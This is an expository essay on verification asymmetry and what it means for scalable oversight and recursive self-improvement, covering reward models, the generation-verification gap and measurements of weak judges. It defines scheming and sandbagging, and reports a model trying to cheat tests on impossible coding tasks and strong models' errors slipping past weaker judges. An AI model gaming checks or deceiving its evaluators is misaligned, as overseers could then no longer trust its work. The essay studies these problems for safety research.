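# Verification asymmetry as the premise of scalable oversight and recursive self-improvement

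## How judgements train models, and what oversight and self-improvement mean

Verification asymmetry is the idea that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a chapter in the French AI safety centre's textbook, uses the common example of Sudoku. Filling in the grid takes trial and error, but anyone can check a finished one by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Two AI research programmes depend on this idea. Scalable oversight is meant to keep human supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. Recursive self-improvement is the prospect of AI systems improving AI systems with less and less human work. Both need a judge that can select better outputs from a system than choosing at random would. The size of that improvement is called the judging advantage.

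### From a score to a changed model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with state governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences. Judgements enter training in these later stages, which are called post-training.

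The simplest method is rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to each of many questions (10 to 30 or more per question in successful cases, according to Lambert). A judge gives every answer a number. The developers keep the answers with the highest numbers, discard the rest, and train the model to imitate what they kept. Lambert works through a small case with five questions and four answers to each:

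| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we keep the best answer to each question, the selected answers have scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If we instead keep the five best answers overall, we select two answers to question 3 and none to question 5, so training on them would produce a somewhat different model from the same scores. Best-of-N sampling is similar, but it gives the top-scoring answer to the user without changing the model.

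Reinforcement learning also makes use of the bad answers. Its basic update has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and $\Psi$ for how good the answer was. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. The parameters move in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In many versions, $\Psi$ is the answer's score minus the average score. The four answers to question 1 have an average score of 0.425, so $\Psi$ would be +0.275 for the first and −0.225 for the last.

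A model therefore learns only from differences between scores. If it always or never solves a problem, all its answers get the same score and the model is not updated, so many developers train only on problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. If the judge cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, the scores still differ, but the differences are noise. Lambert suggests checking for this by training one copy of the model on answers the judge picked and another on answers picked at random. If the first copy is no better than the second, the scores carried no useful signal. The generation-verification gap, the formal measure of the judging advantage, is based on much the same comparison.

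### Who or what does the judging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, starts with human judgements. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT they ranked four to nine at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model tries, and human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a single one at a dollar or more, and some prompts at over ten dollars.

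Developers therefore fit a reward model to the labellers' choices. This is a second language model, altered so that it outputs one number $r$ for any answer. The usual way of fitting it assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model then scores answers that no labeller has seen, and it can score them wrongly. Selecting outputs for high scores also selects for the reward model's errors, an effect known as optimisation pressure. Developers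 commonly limit this effect with a penalty that grows as the model being trained diverges from a frozen earlier copy.

The judge can also be an ordinary language model with instructions. With an influential prompt written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the model reads a question and two answers, writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict. It is instructed to ignore the answers' length and order. Such a verdict costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic built on this idea, a language model compares answers using principles written by people, such as truthfulness, and its verdicts replace human labellers' choices. As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human labels noisy but low in bias, and AI labels consistent but biased. For example, language models are known to favour their own answers over those of other models. In training, noise tends to average out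 over thousands of labels, but a bias remains and the model learns it.

An executable check determines the reward by running the model's output, without relying on human taste or a reward model. If the task is to write a program that returns the nth Fibonacci number, a unit test runs the program on inputs with known results (0 for the input 0, 1 for 1, 55 for 10). The reward is 1 if every result matches and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully on rewards of this kind, and the rest of the industry soon followed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and uses "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without one.

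By that standard a unit test falls a little short of a verifier, since a program that only stored the numbers 0, 1 and 55 would also pass the Fibonacci test. Lambert considers models fairly robust to over-optimisation in checkable domains. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites some evidence against this view. In an Anthropic result from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but they show that a model can try to pass the check instead of doing the task.

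### Alignment, and tasks without an answer key

No unit test exists for alignment, the property that safety researchers most want to establish. An AI system is aligned if it acts in accordance with human values and intentions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines misalignment as a difference between the system's goals and the intentions or interests of the people who develop or deploy it. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the system pretends to be aligned while it does this, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid further safeguards. Some writers use the word only for systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Bowkis and colleagues use it more broadly, but under their definition isolated misbehaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in a reward, is not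 enough to make a system a schemer.

A scheming system is harder to judge than one that makes honest mistakes, because it can choose its outputs to pass the judge's checks. CeSIA compares the problem to software security, where the person checking has to rule out every hole because an attacker needs only one. In that situation, checking outputs may well be harder than producing them.

Even without deception, some tasks are harder to judge than others. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. But a fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise one at a glance,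 and their labels make good training data. Bowkis and colleagues think much ordinary writing is also easy to judge without clear criteria, which would explain why language models have become good at it.

Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. For example, after a model passes a set of honesty tests, somebody has to decide what the result implies about a future model that is more capable and will meet situations the tests never covered. There is no answer key, and experts may all err in the same direction, in which case asking more of them does not help. Bowkis and colleagues point to the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted on little evidence until experiment and new theory corrected the mistake. With a dangerous AI system, the corresponding experiment would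 be to deploy it and see what happens, and the correction could come too late.

The boundaries also depend on who is judging. A question may be easy for a lawyer to supervise but hard for everyone else. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such questions in research as stand-ins for hard-to-supervise ones, because an expert can provide the correct answers needed to check a layperson's judgements.

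### Scalable oversight

Plain RLHF relies on labellers understanding the outputs they judge. Jan Leike made this point in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with Filan, when he co-led a team at OpenAI working on aligning superintelligent systems. He expected RLHF to fail once AI systems did more research than people could read in detail. The human would then be a weak judge, meaning a person or model less capable at the task than the system it judges.

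Scalable oversight covers methods meant to keep supervision accurate under those conditions. Leike described it to Filan as a collection of techniques that use AI to help humans evaluate difficult tasks. CeSIA defines it by its goal, which is accurate feedback even on tasks beyond the best human experts. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes a program and a second model critiques it. People are bad at finding bugs, but confirming one takes much less skill once the critique identifies the line. Other methods split a large question into parts small enough for a person to judge, or have two models argue against each other.

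An alternative is to train on tasks that people can supervise and rely on generalisation, meaning that the trained behaviour carries over to tasks they cannot supervise. This makes judging easier during training, but somebody still has to check whether the behaviour carried over. For a hard-to-supervise task, that means judging the outputs that were too hard to judge in the first place.

### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

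Chen and colleagues complain that writers on self-improvement use the same terms for very different things. In its narrower sense, self-improvement means self-judged training, in which a single model produces answers, scores them and trains on its own scores. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) because a reward model fitted to people's choices may be limited to the human level of performance, and because it stays frozen while the model it trains gets better. They had Llama 2 70B generate candidate answers and score them, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and ran this cycle three times. Both the answers and the scoring improved, and the final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. That leaderboard also uses a language model as judge, so the result shows one automatic judge agreeing with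 another and is weaker evidence that people would have found the answers better.

In the wider sense of self-improvement, AI systems carry out the research that produces their successors. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a more capable one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that this process can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and the computers they all use, without any single program having to rewrite its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise takes "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, whether through better code and designs, better training data or a better division of labour among agents.

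Much AI assistance falls short of recursive self-improvement. An agent that speeds up a model's training improves a product of research, but the research process itself may be no more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses the term only when the research process is applied to itself, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires the gains of one cycle to add to the capacity for the next. Chen and colleagues repeat Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026. That figure therefore measures assistance and does not establish whether any such loop exists. Nearly all the papers in their survey study a more modest arrangement, in which an automatic signal scores the improvements and people audit the outcome.

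### Where the shared assumption enters

Improvement in either sense requires an evaluator that defines "better", and Chen and colleagues regard the evaluator's reliability as the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they survey. In self-judged training, the same model writes and judges the answers, and it has to judge them better than it writes them. If it has learned a false rule about integrals, it will apply that rule both when answering and when scoring, and so give wrong answers high marks. Errors shared by the writer and the judge are called correlated errors, and selecting answers by the judge's scores does not remove them.

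Simonds and Lopez (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, say their method works because of the asymmetry between generating and verifying. They trained models without reference solutions on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and on problems from the MIT Integration Bee. When a Qwen 2.5 7B model also wrote its own practice problems, it improved by 8 per cent over its starting point. Both tasks have answers that are clearly right or wrong. One can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic and an integral by differentiating it, so the experiment leaves open whether a model could train itself in the same way to give honest advice.

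In oversight, the judge and the producer are different parties, and the judge is less capable, so it must be able to assess work it could not produce. If people could only assess work that they could have done themselves, their feedback would stop being useful at about the human level, which is where scalable oversight is supposed to take over. CeSIA therefore treats verification being easier than generation as a condition of scalable oversight methods, and Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the same idea their common theme.

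Proposals to automate alignment research combine scalable oversight with recursive self-improvement. Bowkis and colleagues describe one such plan, which uses a sequence of agents. Each agent works with human researchers to provide evidence that its more capable successor is not scheming, and the successor then helps assess the agent after it. A judging advantage would have to hold at every step, on a task that is hard to supervise.

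## The judging advantage defined and measured

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for a comparison much like Lambert's, between a judge's picks and random ones. Its generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers a judge selects minus the average quality of all the answers the model wrote. Measuring the gap requires no retraining, so the model stays the same and any difference comes from the judging.

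### The formula

Take a model $m$ that answers questions. Write $u(x,y)$ for the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$. On a maths problem this is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average quality over all questions and answers is

$$J(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(x,y)]$$

Without an answer key nobody knows $u$, so a judge $g$ supplies a substitute score $\hat u_g(x,y)$. A function $w$ converts the score into a weight, and multiplying each answer's probability by its weight gives a new distribution over answers:

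$$m[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \;\propto\; m(y \mid x)\cdot w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for scores that reach a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the earlier model corresponds to a weight that grows exponentially with the score, so badly rated answers become rarer but never quite disappear. The gap is the change in average quality:

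$$\mathrm{gap}(m,g) = J(m[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(m)$$

If a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, and 64 per cent of the answers that pass the judge are right, the gap is 24 percentage points. On a single question, the gap equals the covariance between the weight $w$ the judge gives an answer and the answer's true quality $u$, divided by the average weight, or $\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)/\mathbb{E}[w]$. It is positive whenever the judge tends to give more weight to better answers. The covariance is taken over the answers the model gives, so the gap depends on the model, the judge and the task. For example, a judge that is good at catching arithmetic errors may produce no gap for a model that never makes them.

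A model that already gets 99 per cent right leaves room for a gap of one point at most, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room that was left for improvement:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(m,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m[w(\hat u_g)]}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}[u(x,y)]}{U_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}[u(x,y)]}\right]$$

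Here $U_{\max}$ is the best possible quality.

A model improves by training on the selected answers if three conditions hold. First, its answers must vary in quality, since a model that always writes the same answer gives the judge nothing to choose between. Second, the judge's scores must be informative, and the gap measures this. Third, the retrained model must reproduce the quality of the selected answers. If its quality falls short of theirs by at most $\varepsilon$, the improvement is at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

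Accuracy can also rise after retraining for reasons unrelated to judging. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two of the models were more accurate after one round than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to write the final answer in the format that the marking script expected. Comparing only the accuracy before and after training would wrongly attribute this gain to the judge.

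### A filter worked through

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers is sound. A judge accepts a share $t$ of the sound answers and a share $f$ of the flawed ones. Out of all answers, $pt$ are sound and accepted, and $(1-p)f$ are flawed and accepted, so the share of sound answers among the accepted ones is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With 40 per cent sound answers to begin with, three judges give very different results:

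| Sound answers accepted ($t$) | Flawed answers accepted ($f$) | Sound share after judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% | +24 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 32% | −8 points |

Subtracting $p$ from the formula shows what decides the outcome:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Everything except $t-f$ is positive (unless all answers are sound or none are). A judge helps if it accepts sound answers more often than flawed ones, does nothing if it accepts both equally often, and is worse than no judge if it accepts flawed answers more often. The last case can arise without malice, for example if flawed answers are longer or more confidently worded and the judge favors those traits.

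A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If 90 per cent of a model's answers are sound, a judge that accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time and has a gap of zero. The gap also depends on the producer's accuracy, even if the judge stays the same. The judge in the table's top row, with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, raised a producer from 40 per cent to 64, a gain of 24 points. It would raise a producer at 90 per cent to 96, a gain of only 6 points. Yet its relative gap would be larger, because it would close 60 per cent of the distance to perfect accuracy instead of 40 per cent.

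Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the same quantity "verifier gain". It describes the limit in which a model can keep trying until the judge accepts an answer. They tested its predictions on 144 pairings of producer and judge, with at most ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains correlated with the real ones, considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

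Applying the formula to a whole benchmark at once can overstate a judge's ability to choose between answers. If a judge accepted every answer to the easy questions and rejected every answer to the hard ones, the accepted pool would look much better than the original, even though the judge had never picked a better answer over a worse one to the same question. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this by reweighting the answers to each question separately.

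### Who judges whom

The claim that checking is easier than producing covers three comparisons. Self-judged training needs a positive gap when a model judges its own answers, $\mathrm{gap}(m,m)$. Scalable oversight needs a positive gap when the judge is less capable than the producer. If the overseer is a person, $t$ and $f$ are that person's and depend on their expertise, the time they have and how convincing a wrong answer looks.

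Success in one comparison does not imply success in another. A model judging its own output has all the producer's knowledge but is prone to accept its own mistakes. A weaker model from another developer may not share those mistakes, but it may lack the knowledge to detect them. All the measurements below use language models as judges, so they apply to human judges only by analogy.

When people judge hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, $f$ may exceed $t$, and adding experts then makes the result worse. Suppose three experts judge independently, each accepting 50 per cent of sound answers and 70 per cent of flawed ones. A majority vote among them accepts 50 per cent of sound answers and 78 per cent of flawed ones. The share of accepted answers that are sound falls from 32 per cent with one expert to 30 per cent with three.

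### The base models of 2023 and 2024

Song and colleagues measured the gap on Llama, Qwen and Yi base models, which had not gone through post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. They compared several ways of judging. In the multiple-choice version, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" over "Incorrect". In the reasoning versions, the model writes a short justification before it gives a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. They also held knockout tournaments between pairs of answers.

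The results for the four Qwen-2 models depend heavily on the task. The models are ordered by number of parameters, in billions. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and Natural Questions is a set of trivia questions. All results are in percentages or percentage points.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: answers right | 26.2 | 48.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K: gap | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
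| GSM8K: relative gap | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| Natural Questions: answers right | 6.5 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4×4 sudoku: answers right | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 4×4 sudoku: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

On school maths, the gap is a few points and shows no clear trend with model size. The relative gap does grow with size, and Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a stable way of judging, it rises linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The pattern was much less regular when they repeated part of the work on post-trained chat models.

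They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, though their own results are mixed. Qwen-2 0.5B gained almost nothing when it reasoned about its answers, but it gained about 3 to 5 points with most of the multiple-choice settings.

Filtering by multiple-choice judging also lowered accuracy in some cases. Qwen-1.5 14B got 64 per cent of the GSM8K problems right, but keeping only the fifth of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the model reasoned before giving its verdict, filtering raised accuracy by 1.8 points. So the choice of prompt alone can turn a judging advantage into a disadvantage, and nobody would notice without an answer key. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of check helped somewhat. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods that each raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points raised it by 3.7 points together, which suggests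 that their errors only partly overlap.

Models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to trivia questions. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either saw the fact in training or did not, so checking the answer adds no information. The sudoku result surprised them more. A completed 4×4 grid has only four rows, four columns and four quadrants to check, yet most models could not pick out their own correct solutions. Only the largest could, and for Qwen-2 72B the share of correct grids rose from 9 to 26 per cent. A judge has to be able to carry out the check, whatever complexity theory implies about sudoku in general. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of maths marking in pre-training but little sudoku marking, though they admit that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

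The experiment most relevant to oversight paired different models as producer and judge, within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the judge's capability when the producer was held fixed. For a given judge, it shrank as the producer became more capable, because a better model's errors are harder to spot. Both trends work against a weak judge, and Song and colleagues warn that the gap may not be positive when a smaller model judges a larger one. The sudoku result also shows that a judge without the necessary skill can fail even when a task is easy to check in principle.

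### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Two years later, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a clear judging advantage on facts, where Song and colleagues had found almost none. The paper distinguishes three kinds of gap. A computational gap exists where solving a problem takes more work than checking a solution, as with sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists where people recognise great prose they could not write. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it, which psychologists have long studied in people.

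To control what the models had seen, the study used 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. It trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them after every pass through the data. Every model learned to confirm a fact before it could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. With enough exposure the two abilities usually converged, so the advantage is largest for facts a model has partly learned.

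Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. It accepted correct scores 80 per cent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 per cent of the time. With $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.12$ in the filter formula, 87 per cent of accepted answers would be sound.

That figure is too optimistic as an estimate of self-improvement. The researchers made up the wrong scores, whereas in self-judged training the wrong answers are the model's own guesses, which it presumably finds more plausible. Davidson and colleagues treat the two situations separately but did not have a model select among its own answers. Song and colleagues did. This difference in method, the newer models and the different test questions probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

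Davidson and colleagues' third experiment shows how a model can come to accept plausible wrong answers. They changed the answer to a fact the model had learned and trained it only on the new version. The model then produced the new answer, but when asked to judge, it accepted both. Training had added the new answer without teaching the model that the old one was false. Commercial models had a milder version of this problem with the weekly American singles chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than another song from the top ten.

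This is the most encouraging of these results for a weak judge, since it implies that a model can recognise answers it could not have produced. But the study did not have weaker models judge stronger models' answers, and two of its findings are less encouraging. Smaller versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which developers typically train to imitate the larger ones, kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. In the filter's terms, $t$ is largely preserved while $f$ rises. On stock market data, where both model families were right more than 90 per cent of the time, they failed on the same items more than twice as often as chance would predict, so a second judge from another company is not fully independent.

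### Repeated rounds

A small gap could still add up to a large improvement if a model kept it through many rounds of judging and retraining. Song and colleagues tested this with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for the 7B and the 72B model. With multiple-choice judging, the 7B model's gap was nearly gone after one round. On a harder set of maths problems, the decline took about four rounds.

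They looked for the cause in the variety of the answers, using pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Pass@k rose from round to round for small $k$, as it should if the model is improving, but fell for large $k$. The model had become more consistent, and on some questions it had settled on a wrong answer and stopped producing the rare right one.

Two further runs on the 7B model support this explanation. The variety did not decline when the judge was an answer key, which filtered out every wrong answer, but it declined as before when the judge was the 72B model. Even a more capable judge accepts some wrong answers, and repeated training concentrates on those. A judge weaker than the producer will presumably accept more of them.

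Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model loses when it judges its own solutions instead of having them checked against an answer key. They used puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is who from what the islanders say. Each puzzle has exactly one correct answer, and adding islanders makes it harder. The model judged each of its own solutions several times, and the researchers kept only those on which its verdicts mostly agreed. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected.

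These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people:

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with revision after feedback | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, small puzzles and then larger ones | 44.8% |
| Answer key, one round | 46.6% |
| Answer key, small puzzles and then larger ones | 53.3% |

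Qi and colleagues put the typical shortfall at 8 to 13 points, measured from each self-judged result to the best result with an answer key. Some of those comparisons are with runs that had more training. When training is matched, one round of self-judging fell 6 points short of one round with the key, and the two-stage version fell 8.5 points short. In both cases, training on the model's own verdicts produced about 62 per cent of the gain from training with the key.

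Here too the gains shrank with each round, from 9.7 points in the first to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. These are the best results among four settings for how consistent the model's verdicts had to be. Under the other three, the model was less accurate after the third round than after the best second round. When the researchers replaced the third round with one round of training on the answer key, accuracy jumped to 52.6 per cent. So the model could still learn from these puzzles, but training on its own verdicts no longer helped much. Self-judging also left the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts largely unchanged, which suggests that it made the model more reliable at what it could already do and added few new abilities.

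The larger Gemma 3 12B is the exception. It wrote feedback on its own failed solutions, revised them and trained on the pairs of failed and repaired attempts. Its score rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 when it trained with the answer key. The comparison slightly favours self-feedback, because the run with the key only filtered finished solutions and didn't revise them, but it shows that a capable enough model can do nearly as well without the key on puzzles of this kind. The gains were small on material that is harder to check. After training on a mixed set of problems, including some proofs and open science questions, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on one maths benchmark, 2.9 on another and none on GSM8K.

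Qi and colleagues did not test a weak judge on a stronger producer, but the results for their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, suggest that a judge very poor at a task has little to offer a more capable producer, even on puzzles with a single definite solution. The model solved 7.8 per cent of the puzzles. Training with an answer key raised that to 12.5 per cent, so the model was able to learn. Training with its own verdicts raised it to 8.4 per cent in one of four settings and lowered it in the other three.

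### Judges from another family

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, a judge that makes different mistakes should do better. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, from sudoku and matrix multiplication to general knowledge. Judges gained least on their own answers, somewhat more on answers from other models in the same family, and most on answers from other families. The gain from judging was smaller when the producer and judge gave more similar answers.

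When acting as judges, models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. This is direct evidence of correlated errors, and it suggests that the correlation grows as models improve.

Lu and colleagues' results also revise Song and colleagues' findings on self-judging. They too found some gain for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, but it was minimal for Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had been post-trained for long chains of reasoning. They attribute this to the reasoning models already checking their work as they write. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found signs of self-checking in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of the older models' answers. Such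 phrases are a crude sign of real checking, but if that explanation is right, reasoning models have already used up most of the advantage that self-judged training was supposed to exploit, at least when the judge is the same model with a different prompt.

A second model can be useful without writing a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the question and the finished answer to another model and record how much probability it assigns to each token of the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the measure is

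$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

where $p_v$ is the second model's probability for a token, given the question and the answer so far. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Its own confidence gives no warning. Qwen2.5-7B assigns a low probability to "1942", so the measure is high and flags a likely error.

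The reported score is how often such a measure ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, which corresponds to $t = f$ in the filter. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In the most striking case, Qwen-7B scored 0.90 when reading the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, while OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.50.

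Across the pairs on MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no significant link between the size of the judge's lead in capability and the quality of the signal. They conclude that a different background can be enough and that the judge need not be more capable. Their evidence does not establish this for weaker judges, because the judge was the more accurate model in the pairs they report in detail. Models of equal size can differ in ability, as Qwen-7B answered 72 per cent of MMLU correctly and OLMo-7B only 56 per cent. On open trivia questions a stronger judge did help, while for some pairs the producer's own uncertainty was the better signal.

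### Weak judges and strong producers

The experiments closest to the oversight problem come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge each other's answers to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, so most judges faced some producers weaker than themselves and some stronger. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that every producer had got wrong at least once when measuring how often judges caught wrong answers.

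Judges of nearly every strength accepted most of the right answers from every model, but their ability to reject wrong answers depended heavily on which model wrote them. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Some of that drop may be because the two Qwen models are related, but the same trend appeared for nearly all judges and in all three subjects.

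If 40 per cent of answers are right to begin with and the judge accepts all of them, which is a generous assumption, filtering at these rates would raise the share of right answers to 68 per cent for the weaker producer and 45 per cent for the stronger one. A strong producer would normally start higher, but from 80 per cent the same judge would raise the share only to 83 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the wrong answers to see what had changed. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to make one mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The result reads like a correct solution, so a judge that looks for signs of carelessness will find none.

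Harder problems also lower $t$. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so when they get a hard problem wrong, they reject right answers. In a sample of right answers to hard problems that judges had rejected, 39 per cent of the rejections involved such a mistake. A judge that works this way relies on its ability to produce the answer, so the supposed asymmetry disappears. On the hardest verbal reasoning problems, judges did worse than random guessing, accepting wrong answers more often than right ones, as in the bottom row of the filter table.

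A stronger judge did not always help much more than a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges of maths answers. GPT-4o was clearly more useful when weaker producers answered problems of medium difficulty. The two judges were close on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on the work of strong producers, because neither added more than about 10 points. Judging helped producers of low to medium strength most. On one group of fairly easy problems, GPT-4o's filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, mainly because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch.

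## The argument from a judging advantage to safe oversight

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), written well before the measurements of weak judges described above, argues that a judging advantage could make AI oversight safe. It defends OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that produces alignment research. People would evaluate the system's work instead of solving the alignment problem themselves, and would discard whatever they could not evaluate rigorously. This saves effort only if evaluating work is easier than producing it, which Leike said holds as a very general principle.

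He did not set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Judging is easier than producing for the tasks that matter.
2. This holds for the judge we have, who is weaker than the system that produces the work.
3. It still holds after developers have trained the system to score well with that judge.
4. The properties that people can judge include the ones that safety depends on.

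If all four are true, people can train a system more capable than themselves and safely use what it produces. If any is false, people may approve unsafe work without noticing.

### Whether judging is easier at all

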